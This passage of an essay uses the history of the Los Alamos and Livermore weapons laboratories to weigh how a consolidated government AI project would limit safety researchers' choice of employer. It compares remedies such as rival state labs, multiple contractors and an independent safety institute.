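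Others thought that Los Alamos was neglecting the weapon. Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) describes a senior Defense Department official's dissatisfaction with Los Alamos. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Markoff's *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011) cites the researcher Sybil Francis's view that it was meant to compete with Los Alamos and produce new ideas. Teller gave up a job in Chicago, where his friends were, to join.

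*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) shows how much the laboratory's founding depended on the people and resources already available. Hacker was Livermore's own historian, but drew on letters and reports from the time. Hacker calls the traditional story partisan and incomplete. In that story, the hydrogen bomb's supporters left a laboratory that was reluctant to work on it and Livermore was founded to pursue it, which looks like sorting by mission.

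Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, took over an old naval air station at Livermore in 1950 to build a giant particle accelerator. In February that year Herbert York, a young Berkeley physicist, heard that the hydrogen bomb programme at Los Alamos was short of staff and flew there to offer help. Berkeley sent 54 scientists and technologists to work on a measurement for a 1951 test. The group then broke up, and most members went back to ordinary research.

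The young physicists had shown their ability, and Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, later said that they had changed their minds about a second laboratory partly because this experienced group could staff it. York became the laboratory's first director and recruited largely through his Berkeley connections. Many of the staff therefore probably came because of where they worked and whom they knew, rather than because they felt more strongly about the hydrogen bomb than people at Los Alamos did.

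Opponents of the hydrogen bomb did not sort themselves neatly by belief either. The physicist Hans Bethe at first refused to work on it, but helped once a design seemed likely to succeed. Los Alamos tested the first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, two months after Livermore opened, while Livermore's first tests, in 1953, failed. A few leaders did choose a laboratory based on their beliefs, but most of the evidence concerns famous people. Nobody seems to have asked ordinary staff at both laboratories what they thought.

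### Where the comparison fails

A government that created a consolidated AI project would have to break up teams that people had already chosen to join, whereas Groves and Oppenheimer had to build new ones.

Physicists who refused weapons work could go back to a university and do excellent physics. Rotblat moved into medical research. Safety researchers who leave frontier AI may lose access to the systems they want to study, so they would give up more of their profession by leaving. However, they might find it easier to continue the work abroad, since a small group can study AI models on rented computers but cannot build a reactor.

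The products differ too. Gibbons quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful general-purpose AI model. Much of today's safety research is meant to prevent harm from millions of ordinary users. If a government project kept its models secret, some of that work would disappear, and the researchers who do it might have to learn a different job or leave.

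### Ways to keep some choice

One remedy is to have two state labs. In the model, a researcher who prefers one lab's mission has a θ of 0.3 there and 0.1 at the other. If the labs can bid freely, the other lab can offer a bonus of up to 0.5, the full value of a success, and the preferred lab must then pay 0.3 instead of the 0.1 that a monopsony would pay. But if the government puts both labs on one pay scale, or gives them the same mission, the second lab helps the researcher little.

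Los Alamos and Livermore had separate leaders, but the University of California ran both. They competed mostly over who would design the next weapon. According to S&TR, Livermore's magazine, the two shared responsibility for a naval warhead in 1955, and Livermore won the important Polaris missile warhead in 1957. Such laboratories can find errors in each other's work, but rival AI labs could also race to please the same minister. Their rivalry would be safer if the government rewarded them for finding faults in each other's models than if it funded whichever lab had the more powerful model.

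If several contractors supplied staff to the project, a researcher could move from one to another and might get better pay, but the government would still set the project's aims. Replacing a contractor might not help either, because the new one would probably take on most of the old one's employees.

A third possibility is a safety institute with its own head, budget and legal right to test the project's models. It could hire people who are willing to check a dangerous system but not to build one. In the accident example, moving 50 of the 200 researchers to the institute would raise the project's expected accidents from about 0.6 to 1.25. To justify the move, the institute would have to cut expected accidents by half. It might do so if the project had to act on its findings.

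Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed design keeps more of these functions inside the project. Separate teams would pursue different approaches to alignment, another team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and an expert board could refuse permission to train a new model. Researchers could then choose between scientific approaches, and the board could protect them from an impatient director. But even if the project had a good dissent channel, someone who had lost confidence in it as a whole would still have no other employer.

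Forethought suggests limiting a central project to pretraining and safety testing, and requiring it to share models close to the frontier with several private companies. The companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them, so safety researchers could still choose between employers for much of their work. Forethought warns that a government could reverse such an arrangement more easily than it could eliminate real competitors.

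Of these designs, a separate institute seems to offer researchers the most choice without adding another lab that builds frontier models. The choice would be real only if the institute paid as well as the project and researchers could move there with their clearances, without the project director's permission. A researcher whose warnings the project ignored could then credibly threaten to take those warnings to the institute.
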